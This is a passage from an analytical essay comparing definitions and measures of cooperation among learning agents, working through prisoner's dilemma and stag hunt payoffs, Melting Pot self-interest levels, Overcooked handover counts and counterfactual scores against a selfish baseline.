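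In the prisoner's dilemma, the weight α an agent needs in order to cooperate depends on what its partner does. When the partner cooperates, the agent values cooperating at 3 + 3α and defecting at 5, so it prefers to cooperate if α is above 2/3. When the partner defects, the agent values cooperating at 5α and defecting at 1 + α, so it prefers to cooperate if α is above 1/4. An agent with α = 0.5 will therefore cooperate with a defector and defect on a cooperator. This happens because cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 4, while cooperating with a cooperator lowers the agent's own payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by 3.

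Baumann suggests using Bayes' rule to work backwards from an agent's choices to its weight. The observer starts with a probability for each possible weight, then raises or lowers it according to how likely an agent with that weight would be to do what this one did. Suppose all weights start out equally likely, and the agent always picks the option it values more. If it defects on a partner it knows will cooperate, its weight can be at most 2/3. If it then cooperates with a partner it knows will defect, its weight must also be at least 1/4.

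Real agents are harder to interpret, because they make mistakes and may understand the situation differently from the observer. Baumann warns that this could make cooperative behaviour look like defection. An observer can also easily mistake selfishness for cooperation. A purely selfish agent playing against tit-for-tat will cooperate in every round if the game is likely enough to continue. An observer who looked at each round in isolation would conclude that α was at least 2/3 when it was 0.

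The formula also needs an agreed *W*, as Baumann acknowledges, so normative disagreement is a problem here too.

### Five behaviours

The definitions come apart on quite ordinary behaviour. Consider these five cases:

- **Costly help:** someone leaves food at a sick stranger's door and goes away, expecting nothing back.
- **Joint gain at no cost:** two neighbours agree to share a car to work, which saves them both money.
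- **Unintended benefit:** a man leaves his porch lamp on for himself, and it lights his neighbour's path.
- **Failed help:** a driver asks a passer-by to help push a stalled car, and they can't move it.
- **Outsiders' expense:** two shops agree to keep their prices high.

The table applies the definitions of West and colleagues (biological), Tuomela (joint action), Bratman (shared activity), Paternotte (minimal) and Baumann (welfare weight).

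| Behaviour | Biological | Joint action | Shared activity | Minimal | Welfare weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly help | Yes, if such help evolved partly because it benefits recipients | No, there is no joint action | No, there is no shared intention | No, only one person acts | Yes, the weight is above zero |
| Joint gain at no cost | Yes, on the same condition | Yes | Yes | Yes, if rational | Unclear, as any weight fits |
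| Unintended benefit | No | No | No | No | Unclear, as any weight fits |
| Failed help | Yes, if such help usually works and evolved for that reason | Yes, as an attempt | Yes, as an attempt | Yes, if trying was rational | Yes, if the passer-by expected a net cost |
| Outsiders' expense | Yes towards each other, on the same condition as costly help | Yes | Yes | Yes, if rational | Depends on whether *W* includes the customers |

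The definitions differ most on help that leaves the helper worse off. Most people would call leaving food for a stranger kind, but the philosophical accounts don't count it as cooperation because the stranger takes no part. The biological definition requires only that the recipient benefits, not that the recipient acts. The welfare weight, meaning how much the giver values the recipient's welfare, depends only on the giver.

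If a behaviour benefits the agent itself, we can't infer the agent's welfare weight from it. A selfish neighbour and a generous one would both share the car, so sharing it doesn't show which kind of neighbour this is. The same is true of hunting stag with a partner who is certain to hunt stag too.

The shops' agreement counts as cooperation on nearly every definition. The philosophical accounts refer only to the participants. The biological account classifies behaviour by its effect on a given recipient, so the same high price can be cooperative towards the other shop and selfish towards the customers. Only the welfare weight can count the customers' losses against the agreement, and only if *W* includes the customers.

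West and colleagues warn that inconsistent terms can lead to disputes "when in fact there is no disagreement", and much of the disagreement in the table is probably of this kind. An observer who knew who gained, what anyone gave up and what everyone intended could fill in most of the cells without contradiction. The exclusion of by-products is a more substantial difference because it helps predict whether the help will continue. The man with the porch lamp will turn it off when he no longer needs the light, even if his neighbour still does, whereas someone who had lit the path for the neighbour would be more likely to leave it on.

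### A number that belongs to the game

Another number, calculated from the same payoffs, is easy to confuse with the welfare weight. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, let players sign a contract to exchange fixed proportions of their future rewards. Each player keeps a share *s* of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. With *n* players, player *i* ends up with

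*s* × (its own reward) + (1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1) × (the sum of the others' rewards)

The game's self-interest level, *s*\*, is the largest share *s* of their own reward that players can keep while every player still gets strictly more by cooperating than by defecting, whatever the others do.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each whatever *s* is, because they swap equal amounts. A player that defects on a cooperator keeps 5*s* and receives nothing from its partner, so it does better by cooperating if *s* is below 0.6. The definition of Willis and colleagues also covers a partner who defects. Against that partner, cooperating yields 5(1 − *s*) and defecting yields 1, so cooperating is better if *s* is below 0.8. To meet both conditions, *s* must be below 0.6. Exactly 0.6 is not low enough, because the player is then indifferent when its partner cooperates and the definition uses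 a strict inequality.

The stag hunt has no such level. When the partner hunts hare, a player who switches to stag loses 3 and the partner gains nothing, so no amount of exchange makes switching worthwhile. Willis and colleagues require that cooperating always raises the total reward, so they don't count the stag hunt as a social dilemma.

For more complex games, Willis and colleagues estimated the level by experiment, using three environments from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent test games. They first trained agents only on their own rewards, adding players one at a time. They then introduced reward exchange and lowered *s* in steps to find the largest value at which the total reward was not statistically worse than the best they had measured. Starting from selfish policies made cooperation less likely to appear by luck.

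In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that regrow more slowly as a patch empties and stop regrowing once it is empty. The estimated level is between 0.29 and 0.33. Together, the agents collected an average of 540 apples at *s* = 0.29 and 295 at *s* = 0.33. In Clean Up, seven agents pick apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river, and the estimated level is between 0.25 and 0.29.

Reward exchange did not help in Externality Mushrooms, where five agents choose between mushrooms that reward only the eater and others that reward the group. Total reward was highest when one agent defected, so the game failed the test for a social dilemma. A selfish agent does better by eating the green mushrooms, whose reward everyone shares, even though the game's design appears to set self-interest against the common good. Eating green mushrooms makes more of them grow, and the agent gets a share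 of the reward when others eat those. Agents that trained with a full group from the start never discovered this.

These self-interest levels are not directly comparable across games with different numbers of players. An agent in Commons Harvest that keeps 0.29 of its reward passes about 0.12 to each of the six others, so it values another agent's apple about 0.4 times as much as its own. An agent in the prisoner's dilemma that keeps 0.6 values its partner's reward 2/3 as much as its own. Commons Harvest therefore has the lower self-interest level but requires less concern for each of the other players.

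Willis and colleagues call the self-interest level "a metric for players' propensity to cooperate", which is easy to misread because the calculation uses only the game's payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the level is 0.6 whether a player always cooperates or always defects. If the payoff for defecting on a cooperator were 4 instead of 5, the level would rise to 0.75. An agent that values its partner's payoff half as much as its own would then switch from defecting on a cooperator to cooperating, without caring any more about its partner than before.

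The experiments separate the game from the agent less cleanly, because the estimate depends on what the trained agents learn. When Willis and colleagues started from agents that had only played alone, groups reached cooperation at values of *s* slightly above the estimated level, though more slowly. The seven agents in Commons Harvest never matched the total that one agent achieved by itself, even when they shared all rewards equally. The published levels therefore describe these games as played by one kind of learner.

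### From evolution to training

Training can stand in for natural selection, since it also strengthens behaviour that scores well. Under the biological definition, an agent then cooperates if it learned to help partly because the help benefited the recipient. Biologists can rarely rerun evolution, but a builder can test for this by removing the recipient's benefit, training the agent again, and checking whether the same behaviour appears. If it does, the benefit was probably a by-product.

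An agent that eats green mushrooms gives the others more of them to eat, and gains from what the others then do. This is arguably cooperation on the biological definition, because it is close to the case in which species A produces extra waste to feed species B. But an agent with a welfare weight of zero would do the same if it understood the game.

The parallel with evolution is weaker when measuring what an agent gives up by helping, because biologists count offspring, whereas a builder chooses what an agent's reward includes. In one recording from Clean Up, an agent that had trained with reward exchange cleaned the river full time and picked no apples, but received a share of what the others picked. This is altruism if its payoff is the apples it picks, but mutual benefit if its payoff is the reward it receives after the exchange. An assessor has to specify which payoff counts before calling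 such an agent altruistic. Language models add another difficulty, because they first learn by imitating text and may pick up a helpful habit that was never reinforced by its effect on a recipient.

Conditions about intentions are harder to apply to machines, although computer scientists have tried. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, defined joint commitment and joint intention in a formal logic of belief, action and time. They argued that a team must "care about the status of the group effort as a whole". Grosz and Kraus (1996), who studied teams of people and computers, described collaboration as working together on a task or towards a shared goal. If a program stores its goals and commitments explicitly, a programmer can look up whether it has the required ones. A neural network has no such labelled entries, so nobody can check Tuomela's conditions this way.

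Some of Bratman's conditions show in behaviour. A tester could block one agent's route and see whether its partner changes its own plan to help, which would be evidence of mutual responsiveness and support. Common knowledge is much harder to test this way, because agents can respond to each other without representing what the other knows. Ritchie's account requires less, since an operator can read an agent's role from its instructions and permissions, and may need to establish only that the agents have a common goal. The account could suit a team of software agents working on one program, but a buyer's agent and a seller's agent may have no common goal beyond closing the deal.

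The welfare weight seems the easiest of these ideas to build into a machine, since a builder can train an agent on *V*₁ + 0.5*V*₂. That fixes the weight in the reward, but the agent may still learn something else, such as a habit of helping the partners it trained with. The builder therefore has to infer from the agent's behaviour how much weight it gives new partners.

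## Can a team's score show that its members cooperate?

A high team score shows that the members cooperated only if they could not have earned it in some other way. Often they could have, because one member may have done nearly all the work. But a group's score is the easiest thing to record about it, and when every member receives the same reward, many researchers take a high score as a sign that the members worked together. For example, *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) compares agents by the total reward they earn with a partner.

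### Kitchens that need two cooks, and kitchens that don't

Much of the evidence comes from Overcooked, a cooking video game that researchers have adapted to test how well AI agents work with people. Two cooks move around a small grid. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait for it to cook, transfer the soup to a dish and carry it to a serving station. Each cook and each counter can hold one object at a time. A delivered soup usually earns 20 points, and both cooks receive the full reward. The cooks' interests are therefore purely common, so cooperating requires skill but no willingness to give anything up.

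Whether the cooks need each other depends on the layout. In one called Forced Coordination, a counter divides the kitchen. One cook can reach the onions and dishes and the other can reach the pots and the serving station, so they have to pass objects over the counter, as *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) explains. In Counter Circuit, a corridor circles a central block of counters and either cook can walk to everything, so one cook could make every soup while the other stood still. The two could also walk less by passing onions across the block.

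Zhang and Kambhampati (2014), in *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning*, had already studied this difference in general terms. They looked for all the conditions that can make a task require cooperation, and showed that a single agent can solve the task when none of them holds. They also showed that deciding whether a task requires cooperation is intractable in general, so no practical method works for every case. The answer is easy to see for a small kitchen, but an assessor may be unable to tell whether one agent could have completed a large software project alone.

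A team's score can also stay the same while its members' shares of the work change. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports a study in which people cooked with an AI agent that could do most of the task by itself. The people seemed to prefer delivering dishes to putting onions in the pot, but this preference made no observable difference to the team's performance.

### Following an onion

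Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, proposed to count how often one player's action relies on something the other player did. They describe actions in STRIPS, a notation that dates from 1971 and was designed for planning programs. Each action has preconditions, which are the facts that must be true before anyone can do it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Let pre(*b*) be the preconditions of action *b*, and let add(*a*) be the facts that action *a* makes true. If one player does *a* and the other later does *b*, the two actions form an interdependent pair when

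add(*a*) ⊆ pre(*b*)

In words, everything that *a* made true is something that *b* needed.

Suppose the AI agent puts an onion on the counter, and the human player picks it up a few steps later. The human can do this only if an onion is there, and the agent's action put it there, so the agent is the giver in this pair and the human is the receiver.

Some pairs are useless, so Biswas and colleagues apply two more conditions:

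- **The pair must serve the goal.** They follow the onion through the rest of the game and count the pair only if the onion ends up in a soup that the team delivers.
- **The pair must not loop.** It doesn't count if the giver later gets the onion back in the same state, or if the receiver had already held it in that state.

Pairs that meet both conditions are called constructive interdependencies. A program can count them from a record of the game, without any information about what the players intended.

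Someone still has to decide which facts to list, and the count can depend on that decision. Biswas and colleagues also give a search-and-rescue example in which a nurse can treat a victim in 20 steps, or in 100 if the room is on fire. A firefighter who puts out the fire is clearly helping, but the nurse could have treated the victim anyway, so the help isn't strictly a precondition. They therefore list "fire extinguished" as a precondition of fast treatment. In another case, the nurse hands over a medical kit to free her hands and takes it back when she needs it. This is useful, but it is also a loop, so they add a label to the kit marking it "passed temporarily". Both repairs are sensible, but in each case the analysts knew which answer they wanted and adjusted the description to get it, so the formal measure still relies partly on the judgment by eye that it should replace.

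### High scores with little help

Biswas and colleagues tested agents trained with FCP, MEP, HSP and COLE. These four methods aim to produce agents that can work with partners they have never met. Each method first creates a varied set of practice partners, then trains an agent to earn as much reward as possible with them.

When agents were paired with copies of themselves in Counter Circuit, the COLE and HSP pairs both scored 120, but the COLE pair averaged 10.2 constructive interdependencies and the HSP pair only 1.8. When the partner was a model trained to imitate human players, the two agents with the highest scores had the fewest constructive interdependencies. HSP scored 160 with 4.5 and MEP scored 140 with 1.05, while COLE scored 100 with 7.5 and FCP scored 100 with 6.0.

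The researchers also wrote a partner program that puts onions on the counter for the other cook to pick up, put in the pot and serve. HSP and FCP never used these onions and scored zero, so a tester could at least see from the score that something was wrong. MEP scored 43, about two soups at the usual 20 points each. Two soups take six onions, and on average less than one of the onions MEP used had come from the partner. A tester who saw only the score would not know that MEP had ignored 76% of its partner's offers.

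Finally, Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students to play with the agents, five of them for a pilot. In the table below, an "offer" is an action by the human player that the agent could have used, such as putting an onion on the counter.

| Agent | Layout | Average score | Constructive interdependencies | Human offers not taken up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | Counter Circuit | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% |
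| MEP | Counter Circuit | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% |
| HSP | Counter Circuit | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% |
| FCP | Counter Circuit | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% |
| COLE | Forced Coordination | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | Forced Coordination | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | Forced Coordination | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | Forced Coordination | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

The correlation between the score and the number of constructive interdependencies was 0.81 in Forced Coordination, where the task requires cooperation, and 0.19 in Counter Circuit, where it doesn't (1 would be a perfect correlation). Biswas and colleagues conclude that the score is a reliable guide to cooperation only when the task requires it.

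The second half of that conclusion is well supported, at least for this game, but the first half is true merely because of how the game is set up. Every soup in Forced Coordination needs three onions and a dish to cross the counter, which makes four handovers. At 20 points a soup, the averages in the table give 3.9 to 4.0 constructive interdependencies per soup for all four agents. The measure is therefore roughly four times the number of soups, so it could hardly fail to agree with the score.

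The human players' opinions of their partners were more favourable than the measure. In Counter Circuit, they gave an average of 3.33 out of 5 to the statement that their partner had responded to their attempts to work together, significantly above the neutral 3. Biswas and colleagues take this as a reason not to rely on questionnaires alone, but it could also be a reason to doubt the measure. A player who puts an onion down to free a hand has made an "offer" by the definition above, but won't feel rejected if the partner leaves it there. A player may also regard a partner who keeps out of the way as responsive, which the measure doesn't count. The questionnaire in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) includes direct questions about whether the agent adapted to the player and whether it frequently got in the way.

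### Rewarding the handovers

If agents ignore their partners because training rewards only soups, the obvious remedy is to reward helpful interaction as well. Biswas and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment with FCP, MEP and HSP, using the reward

task reward + 0.3 × reward for constructive interdependencies

Over 5 million training steps, the agents steadily earned more of the second term, while agents trained in the ordinary way hardly improved on it. Both groups earned about the same task reward.

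This shows that agents can learn to produce more of these interactions without delivering fewer soups, but also that the extra interactions didn't lead to noticeably more soups. An agent with this reward has a reason to pass an onion even when carrying it would be just as quick. The rule against loops at least prevents two agents from earning the bonus by passing one onion back and forth. Biswas and colleagues report only training curves for these agents, so it's still unclear whether people would find them better partners.

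### Actions that go together

A measure that looks for statistical links between agents' actions doesn't need a list of preconditions. Cuervo and Alzate (2020), in *Emergent cooperation through mutual information maximization*, define a cooperation index as

ψ = ρ × *J*

where *J* is how well the whole system performs and ρ is how strongly the agents' actions are correlated. If the agents act independently, ρ is zero, and so is the index, however good the result. This takes care of the case in which several agents do well separately. To calculate ρ, they use mutual information, which is how much one agent's action tells an observer about the others', and divide it by how unpredictable the agents' actions are overall.

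In the prisoner's dilemma, the index would rank some players who defect half the time above players who always cooperate. Suppose two players watch the same coin, and both cooperate on heads and defect on tails. They average 2 each, and each player's move perfectly predicts the other's, so ρ is 1 and the index is 2. Two players who always cooperate get 3 each, but their moves never vary and so carry no information about each other, which makes the index zero. (With the division by unpredictability, ρ is instead undefined, because it is zero divided by zero.)

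Correlation can also have a cause outside the team. Drivers who stop at the same red light act in a highly correlated way without taking any notice of each other.

Cuervo and Alzate tested their idea on ten agents in an apple-picking game much like Commons Harvest. Unlike Overcooked, this game is a social dilemma, because each agent was rewarded only for its own apples. Some groups trained in the ordinary way, and others had a mutual-information term added to their training objective. After 10 million steps, the index averaged 3.00 for the ordinary groups and 14.50 for the others, over 30 runs of each. The index was nearly five times as high, but the average harvest was only 39% higher, at 293 apples per agent compared with 212. The rest of the difference came from the correlation, which the added term directly encouraged.

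Better evidence comes from results that the training did not directly target. The agents trained on mutual information shared the apples more equally. They also spent 82% of their time in the game, compared with 51% for the ordinary groups, whose members more often knocked each other out with a beam. These results suggest that the training made the groups more cooperative. The index adds little to this evidence, and it would have risen even if the harvest had stayed the same.

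### Making a teammate's next move clearer

*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proposes Intended Cooperation Values, a method that doesn't use the reward. It measures how the probabilities that each agent's policy assigns to its possible actions change when a teammate acts. The paper argues that an action often helps teammates more by making them more certain about what to do than by giving them more options.

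Its example has two players who must both reach a target. The first can step on a key that opens a lock blocking the second. Suppose the second player has four possible moves and, while the lock is closed, is equally likely to go down or left. The entropy of this choice, a measure of its uncertainty, is 1 bit, and the maximum for four moves is 2 bits. The method defines certainty as the difference, which is 1 bit. If the second player goes left with 90% probability once the lock is open, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits and the certainty rises to 1.53, so the first player's action gets a credit of 0.53. A key that opened only useless paths would add options without helping. A second version of the method compares what two agents would do in each other's positions and gives credit for actions that bring their choices closer together.

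In a foraging game where all the agents must surround the same apple, this worked as intended. One agent positioned itself below the apple, which made its teammates more certain where to go and raised their expected reward.

In a game of tag, however, the prey became more certain about what to do when a predator came near, presumably because it had to run away, but its expected reward fell. An ultimatum has the same effect in a negotiation. The predators seemed to benefit from leaving each other several options. Either help or a threat can make an agent more certain, and the paper acknowledges that a rise in certainty may indicate a positive or a negative contribution. An assessor therefore has to know beforehand which agents are on the same side and whether certainty is useful in that game. The assessor also needs the probabilities each agent assigns to its possible actions, which the owner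 of a commercial system may not want to provide.

### Several measurements instead of one

Each of these measures represents cooperation by a single kind of event. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) argue against replacing the team's reward with any one "coordination score". They suggest keeping the reward and adding several diagnostics chosen for the environment. These cover how much the agents get in each other's way, whether they complete shared tasks, how they divide the work, and how much time they waste.

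Their main test is a simulation in which agents choose tasks scattered over a map, travel to them and carry them out. If several agents choose the same task at once, the nearest one keeps it and the others lose a turn. The researchers trained agents with up to nine learning methods in nine versions of the simulation and compared the methods in pairs, which gave 276 comparisons. In 121 of these, the two teams' average rewards were within 1% of each other. Of those pairs, 38 differed by a factor of at least two in how often agents lost a turn, and nine differed by a factor of at least five in lost turns or in clashes over tasks.

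A large ratio between two small numbers doesn't necessarily matter, and one of their own experiments suggests that the clashes did little harm. They retrained agents from three methods with a penalty for losing a turn. The rate of clashes fell by 22%, 12% and 4%, but the task reward changed by less than 0.4% in every case. This could mean that the reward doesn't reflect a real improvement, or that there was little to improve. How much clashes matter to a buyer depends on their consequences in use. Two robots heading for the same shelf waste a few seconds, but two ambulances heading for the same casualty may leave someone else without help.

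The case for using several diagnostics together is stronger. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, one learning method produced teams that almost never blocked each other. 0.16% of their attempts to move forward failed, compared with 2.3% for another method. Robots that do very little rarely collide, so someone who measured only interference would prefer the first method, even though its teams averaged 0.12 deliveries per episode and the other method's teams averaged 2.7.

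Cardei and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the diagnostics takes judgement and that all three of their environments involve moving around a space. Even with the diagnostics chosen, somebody has to decide which matters more if one team clashes less and another divides the work more evenly.

### Good teams that never interact

A higher count of interactions doesn't always mean a better team. Two cooks who each make their own soups at opposite ends of a kitchen may be an excellent team, but they would have no constructive interdependencies, and if they worked independently, their correlation index would also be zero. Biswas and colleagues restrict their measure to cases where one player's work feeds into the other's. They mention "pooled" interdependence, in which members contribute separately to a common result, but do not measure it.

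Good teammates don't have to pay attention to everything their partners do. In *Who Needs to Know?*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023) show how to separate what an agent must know about its partners from what it can ignore without doing any worse. A driver needs to know which side of the road other people drive on, but not exactly how they accelerate.

The Overcooked results give this objection some support. Biswas and colleagues describe passing onions across Counter Circuit as more efficient than carrying them, but the COLE pair passed far more than the HSP pair and scored the same. Their measure also leaves out some of the coordination in that kitchen. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) describes the kitchen's corridor as one tile wide, so the cooks cannot get past each other. Even cooks who work separately have to move in compatible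 directions, which they can do well or badly. So a low count doesn't show that a team cooperated poorly.

Even given this objection, an agent is at fault if it ignores a partner who is trying to divide the work. The program that put onions on the counter was in effect offering to do the fetching while the other cook did the rest. HSP and FCP didn't do their share, and the team delivered nothing. The results with human players are harder to interpret, because some of them preferred to work alone and some of the onions on the counter were probably not offers.

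A tester can distinguish a team that divides the work from two agents that ignore each other by changing what one of them does. If a cook stops fetching dishes and starts fetching onions, a partner that was sharing the work should take over the dishes, while one following its own routine will carry on as before. The tester can also have each agent work alone for the same length of time. If the pair delivers no more soups than one cook does alone, the second cook added nothing to the total.

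Other researchers avoid the problem by choosing tasks that nobody can do well alone. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) uses only layouts where a high score requires the players to work together. *OvercookedV2* (2025) adds kitchens in which only some players have certain information, so a cook, for example, may have to infer the recipe from the ingredient a partner puts in the pot. A high score in such a kitchen is good evidence that the agents can cooperate, but weaker evidence about whether they will cooperate when they have a choice, which is often what a buyer wants to know.

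Even an agent that accepted every offer in Overcooked might have a welfare weight of zero, because each cook receives the full reward for every soup. To find out, an assessor needs to observe the agent in a situation where helping might not serve its own interest, and estimate what a self-interested agent would have done there.

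## How can behaviour be compared with what a self-interested agent would have done?

Barnett and colleagues propose judging an agent by comparing how well the group did with how well the group would have done with a self-interested agent in the same position. Under this measure, a cook in Overcooked who passes onions over the counter gets no credit, because a selfish cook would pass them too. An agent that leaves the last apples in a patch so that they can regrow does get credit, provided that the group gains and a selfish agent would have eaten them.

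### From a game to a score

The paper's abstract describes the measure as contrastive, contextual and customizable. It is contrastive because the assessor compares what happened with the outcome a self-interested agent would have produced in similar circumstances. It is contextual because the comparison depends on how the other agents behave, so the same act can score differently with different partners. It is customizable because the assessor chooses a horizon in time and space, which presumably means how far ahead and how far away to count consequences.

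The abstract gives no formula. The procedure below is a reconstruction that fits its wording, and the published definition may differ in detail.

1. Hold the co-players' policies fixed, which turns the game into a Markov decision process for the focal agent.
2. Solve that process to find the focal agent's selfish best response within the horizon.
3. Calculate the group's welfare if the focal agent had followed that policy.
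4. Subtract this from the welfare that the focal agent's actual behaviour produced.

If π is the focal agent's policy, π\* is its selfish best response and σ stands for the co-players' policies, the score is

*W*(π, σ) − *W*(π\*, σ)

where *W* is the group's expected welfare within the horizon. A positive score means that the group did better than it would have with a selfish agent, and a negative score means that it did worse.

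Barnett and colleagues report applying their measure to many kinds of behaviour in social dilemmas and predator-prey games. The scores below come from the reconstruction, not from their results, and use the sum of the payoffs as the welfare function.

This procedure avoids some of the problems with counting shots in Gathering. A shot into an empty corner takes the shooter a moment and changes nothing else, so it barely affects the score. A peaceful agent scores about zero where apples are plentiful, because selfish agents learned to be peaceful there too. Where apples are scarce, the same agent scores above zero if its restraint raises the total harvest.

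### Scores in the two small games

| Game | Focal agent | Co-player | Welfare produced | Welfare with a selfish agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperates | Cooperates | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperates | Defects | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defects | Defects | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | Hunts stag | Hunts stag | 8 | 8 | 0 |
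| Stag hunt | Hunts hare | Hunts stag | 3 | 8 | −5 |
| Stag hunt | Hunts stag | Hunts hare | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| Stag hunt | Hunts hare | Hunts hare | 6 | 6 | 0 |

When welfare is the sum of the payoffs, the score equals what the co-players gain minus what the agent gives up. An agent that cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 and its partner gains 3, for a score of +1. An agent that cooperates with a defector gives up 1 and its partner gains 4, for a score of +3. The agent can never earn more than it would by playing the best response, so a positive score always means that the others gained, and by more than the agent gave up.

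An agent that cares less about others can get a higher score. On Baumann's account, an agent needs a welfare weight above 2/3 to cooperate with a cooperator, and doing so scores +1. It needs a weight above only 1/4 to cooperate with a defector, and doing so scores +3. An assessor who tested a mildly concerned agent on defectors and a very concerned one on cooperators would wrongly rank the mildly concerned agent higher.

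If welfare is the sum of payoffs, a gift of money scores zero, because the recipient gains exactly what the giver loses. If the assessor instead uses the smallest payoff as the welfare function, a gift from a rich agent to a poor one scores above zero. Under that rule, cooperating with a cooperator scores +3 (3 against 0) and cooperating with a defector scores −1 (0 against 1), which reverses their order under the sum. The assessor must also choose which agents' payoffs to include, which matters a good deal when cooperation harms outsiders.

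Negative scores are hard to interpret. A hunter who goes for hare while their partner hunts stag scores −5, and also gets a payoff of 3 instead of 4. This hunter may be malicious, badly informed about the partner, or bad at hunting stag. The score depends only on the difference the action made, but Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg argue in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making* that people also consider intention when they judge whether someone helped.

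### The same moves with two different partners

Suppose an agent plays ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with tit-for-tat and cooperates every time. A selfish agent that knew the game would end after ten rounds would cooperate for nine and defect in the tenth, when tit-for-tat could no longer retaliate. It would earn 32 instead of 30, but the pair would earn 59 instead of 60, so constant cooperation scores +1, the difference between the pair's totals.

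If the partner cooperates whatever happens, the record of play is the same, with twenty cooperative moves. But a selfish agent would now defect in all ten rounds and the pair would earn 50, so constant cooperation scores +10.

So to calculate the score, an assessor needs to know how the co-player would have responded to moves the agent never made, which a record of moves doesn't show. An assessor who replayed tit-for-tat's ten cooperative moves against a selfish agent would get +10 for both partners, and would overstate how much the agent had sacrificed for tit-for-tat.

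### How far ahead to look

The assessor can also judge each of the ten rounds separately, by asking what a selfish agent would have done if that round were the last. The table gives both versions of the comparison for four strategies against tit-for-tat.

| Behaviour over ten rounds | Pair's total | Score over the full horizon | Sum of scores, each round judged alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 60 | +1 | +10 |
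| Cooperates nine times, then defects | 59 | 0 | +9 |
| Alternates, defecting first | 50 | −9 | +15 |
| Always defects | 23 | −36 | 0 |

Judged one round at a time, the agent that alternates looks the most cooperative. It gets +3 each time it cooperates while tit-for-tat is punishing its last defection, and 0 each time it defects. The agent that always defects looks neutral, because each defection is the best response in that round. Over the full horizon, it scores −36, because even a selfish agent would have cooperated for nine rounds and left both players much better off.

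An assessor could combine the two approaches by imagining a selfish agent that looks only one round ahead but counting welfare over all ten rounds. That agent would defect throughout and the pair would earn 23, so constant cooperation would score +37. The same twenty cooperative moves can therefore score +1, +10 or +37. The score is close to worthless if an assessor is allowed to choose the horizon after seeing the results.

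The choice of horizon matters most when the partner reacts. If the partner always cooperates, constant cooperation scores +10 whether the assessor looks at one round or ten. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) found that, for simulated agents, the effect of planning further ahead also depended on the partner. When these agents played each other, cooperating now did little to make the partner cooperate later, and deeper planning slightly favoured defection. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating now strongly raised the predicted chance of later cooperation. A longer horizon can make a selfish agent more or less cooperative, so an assessor has to work out which for each partner.

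Comparisons over a short horizon also miss delayed harm. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) shows that even if every routing decision minimises the total cost of the traffic now on a network, the average cost over time can be higher than necessary, because current routing affects later traffic.

One of their examples also shows why the horizon in space matters. Two highways connect two towns, and six people travel between them. Each highway has one stretch that delays each traveller by 10 times the number of people on it, and another that delays them by 50 plus the number of people on it. With three people on each highway, everyone's total delay is 83. A new link between the highways then lets travellers use both of the stretches that are quick when empty. If everyone chooses selfishly, two people end up on each highway and two take the link,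 and everyone's delay rises to 92. Adding a road has made everyone worse off, which is known as Braess' paradox.

Suppose one traveller gives up the link and goes back to one of the highways. That traveller's cost rises from 92 to 93, but the total for all six falls from 552 to 524, so the act scores +28. If the assessor counted only the three travellers now on that highway, the score would be −3, because each one's cost rises by 1.

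### When self-interest is enough

Much of what people call cooperation scores 0 because a self-interested agent would have done the same. When each round has a nine in ten chance of being followed by another, constant cooperation is a selfish best response to tit-for-tat, so an agent that cooperates throughout the game scores 0. Two hunters who catch a stag together also score 0 each, although they get 8 between them and would have got only 6 from hares. A company could be disappointed that its agents score 0 when they deal honestly because it is in their interest.

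In games of pure common interest, no agent can score above zero. Whatever is best for the agent is also best for the group, so a selfish agent already does as much for the group as anyone could. In Overcooked, which is such a game, a score below zero indicates a lack of skill. HSP and FCP, the two agents that left their partner's onions on the counter and delivered nothing, would score well below zero with that partner.

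One reply to this objection is that the score is meant to show whether an agent did more for the group than self-interest required, and in these games the agent did not. An assessor who wants to know how well the group is doing can look at its total payoff. This seems right, but a zero is still easy to misread as evidence of selfishness, because a generous hunter who joins a stag hunter would score 0, as would a selfish one.

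The agents' scores also don't add up to what they gained together. If both players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, each scores +1, for a total of 2, but the pair earns 4 more than if both had defected. If both hunt stag in the stag hunt, their scores add up to 0, but the pair earns 2 more than if both had hunted hares. This happens because each player's score is calculated with the other player's cooperation held fixed.

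The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint gain, avoids this. To calculate it, the assessor considers every order in which the players could switch from the uncooperative act to the cooperative one, and averages what each player's switch adds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the first player to switch adds 3 and the second adds 1, so each gets credit for 2. In the stag hunt, the first adds −3 and the second adds 5, so each gets credit for 1. The credits sum to the joint gain, but someone has to label one act as uncooperative beforehand, and a self-interested baseline was supposed to make that unnecessary.

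### When several selfish policies are equally good

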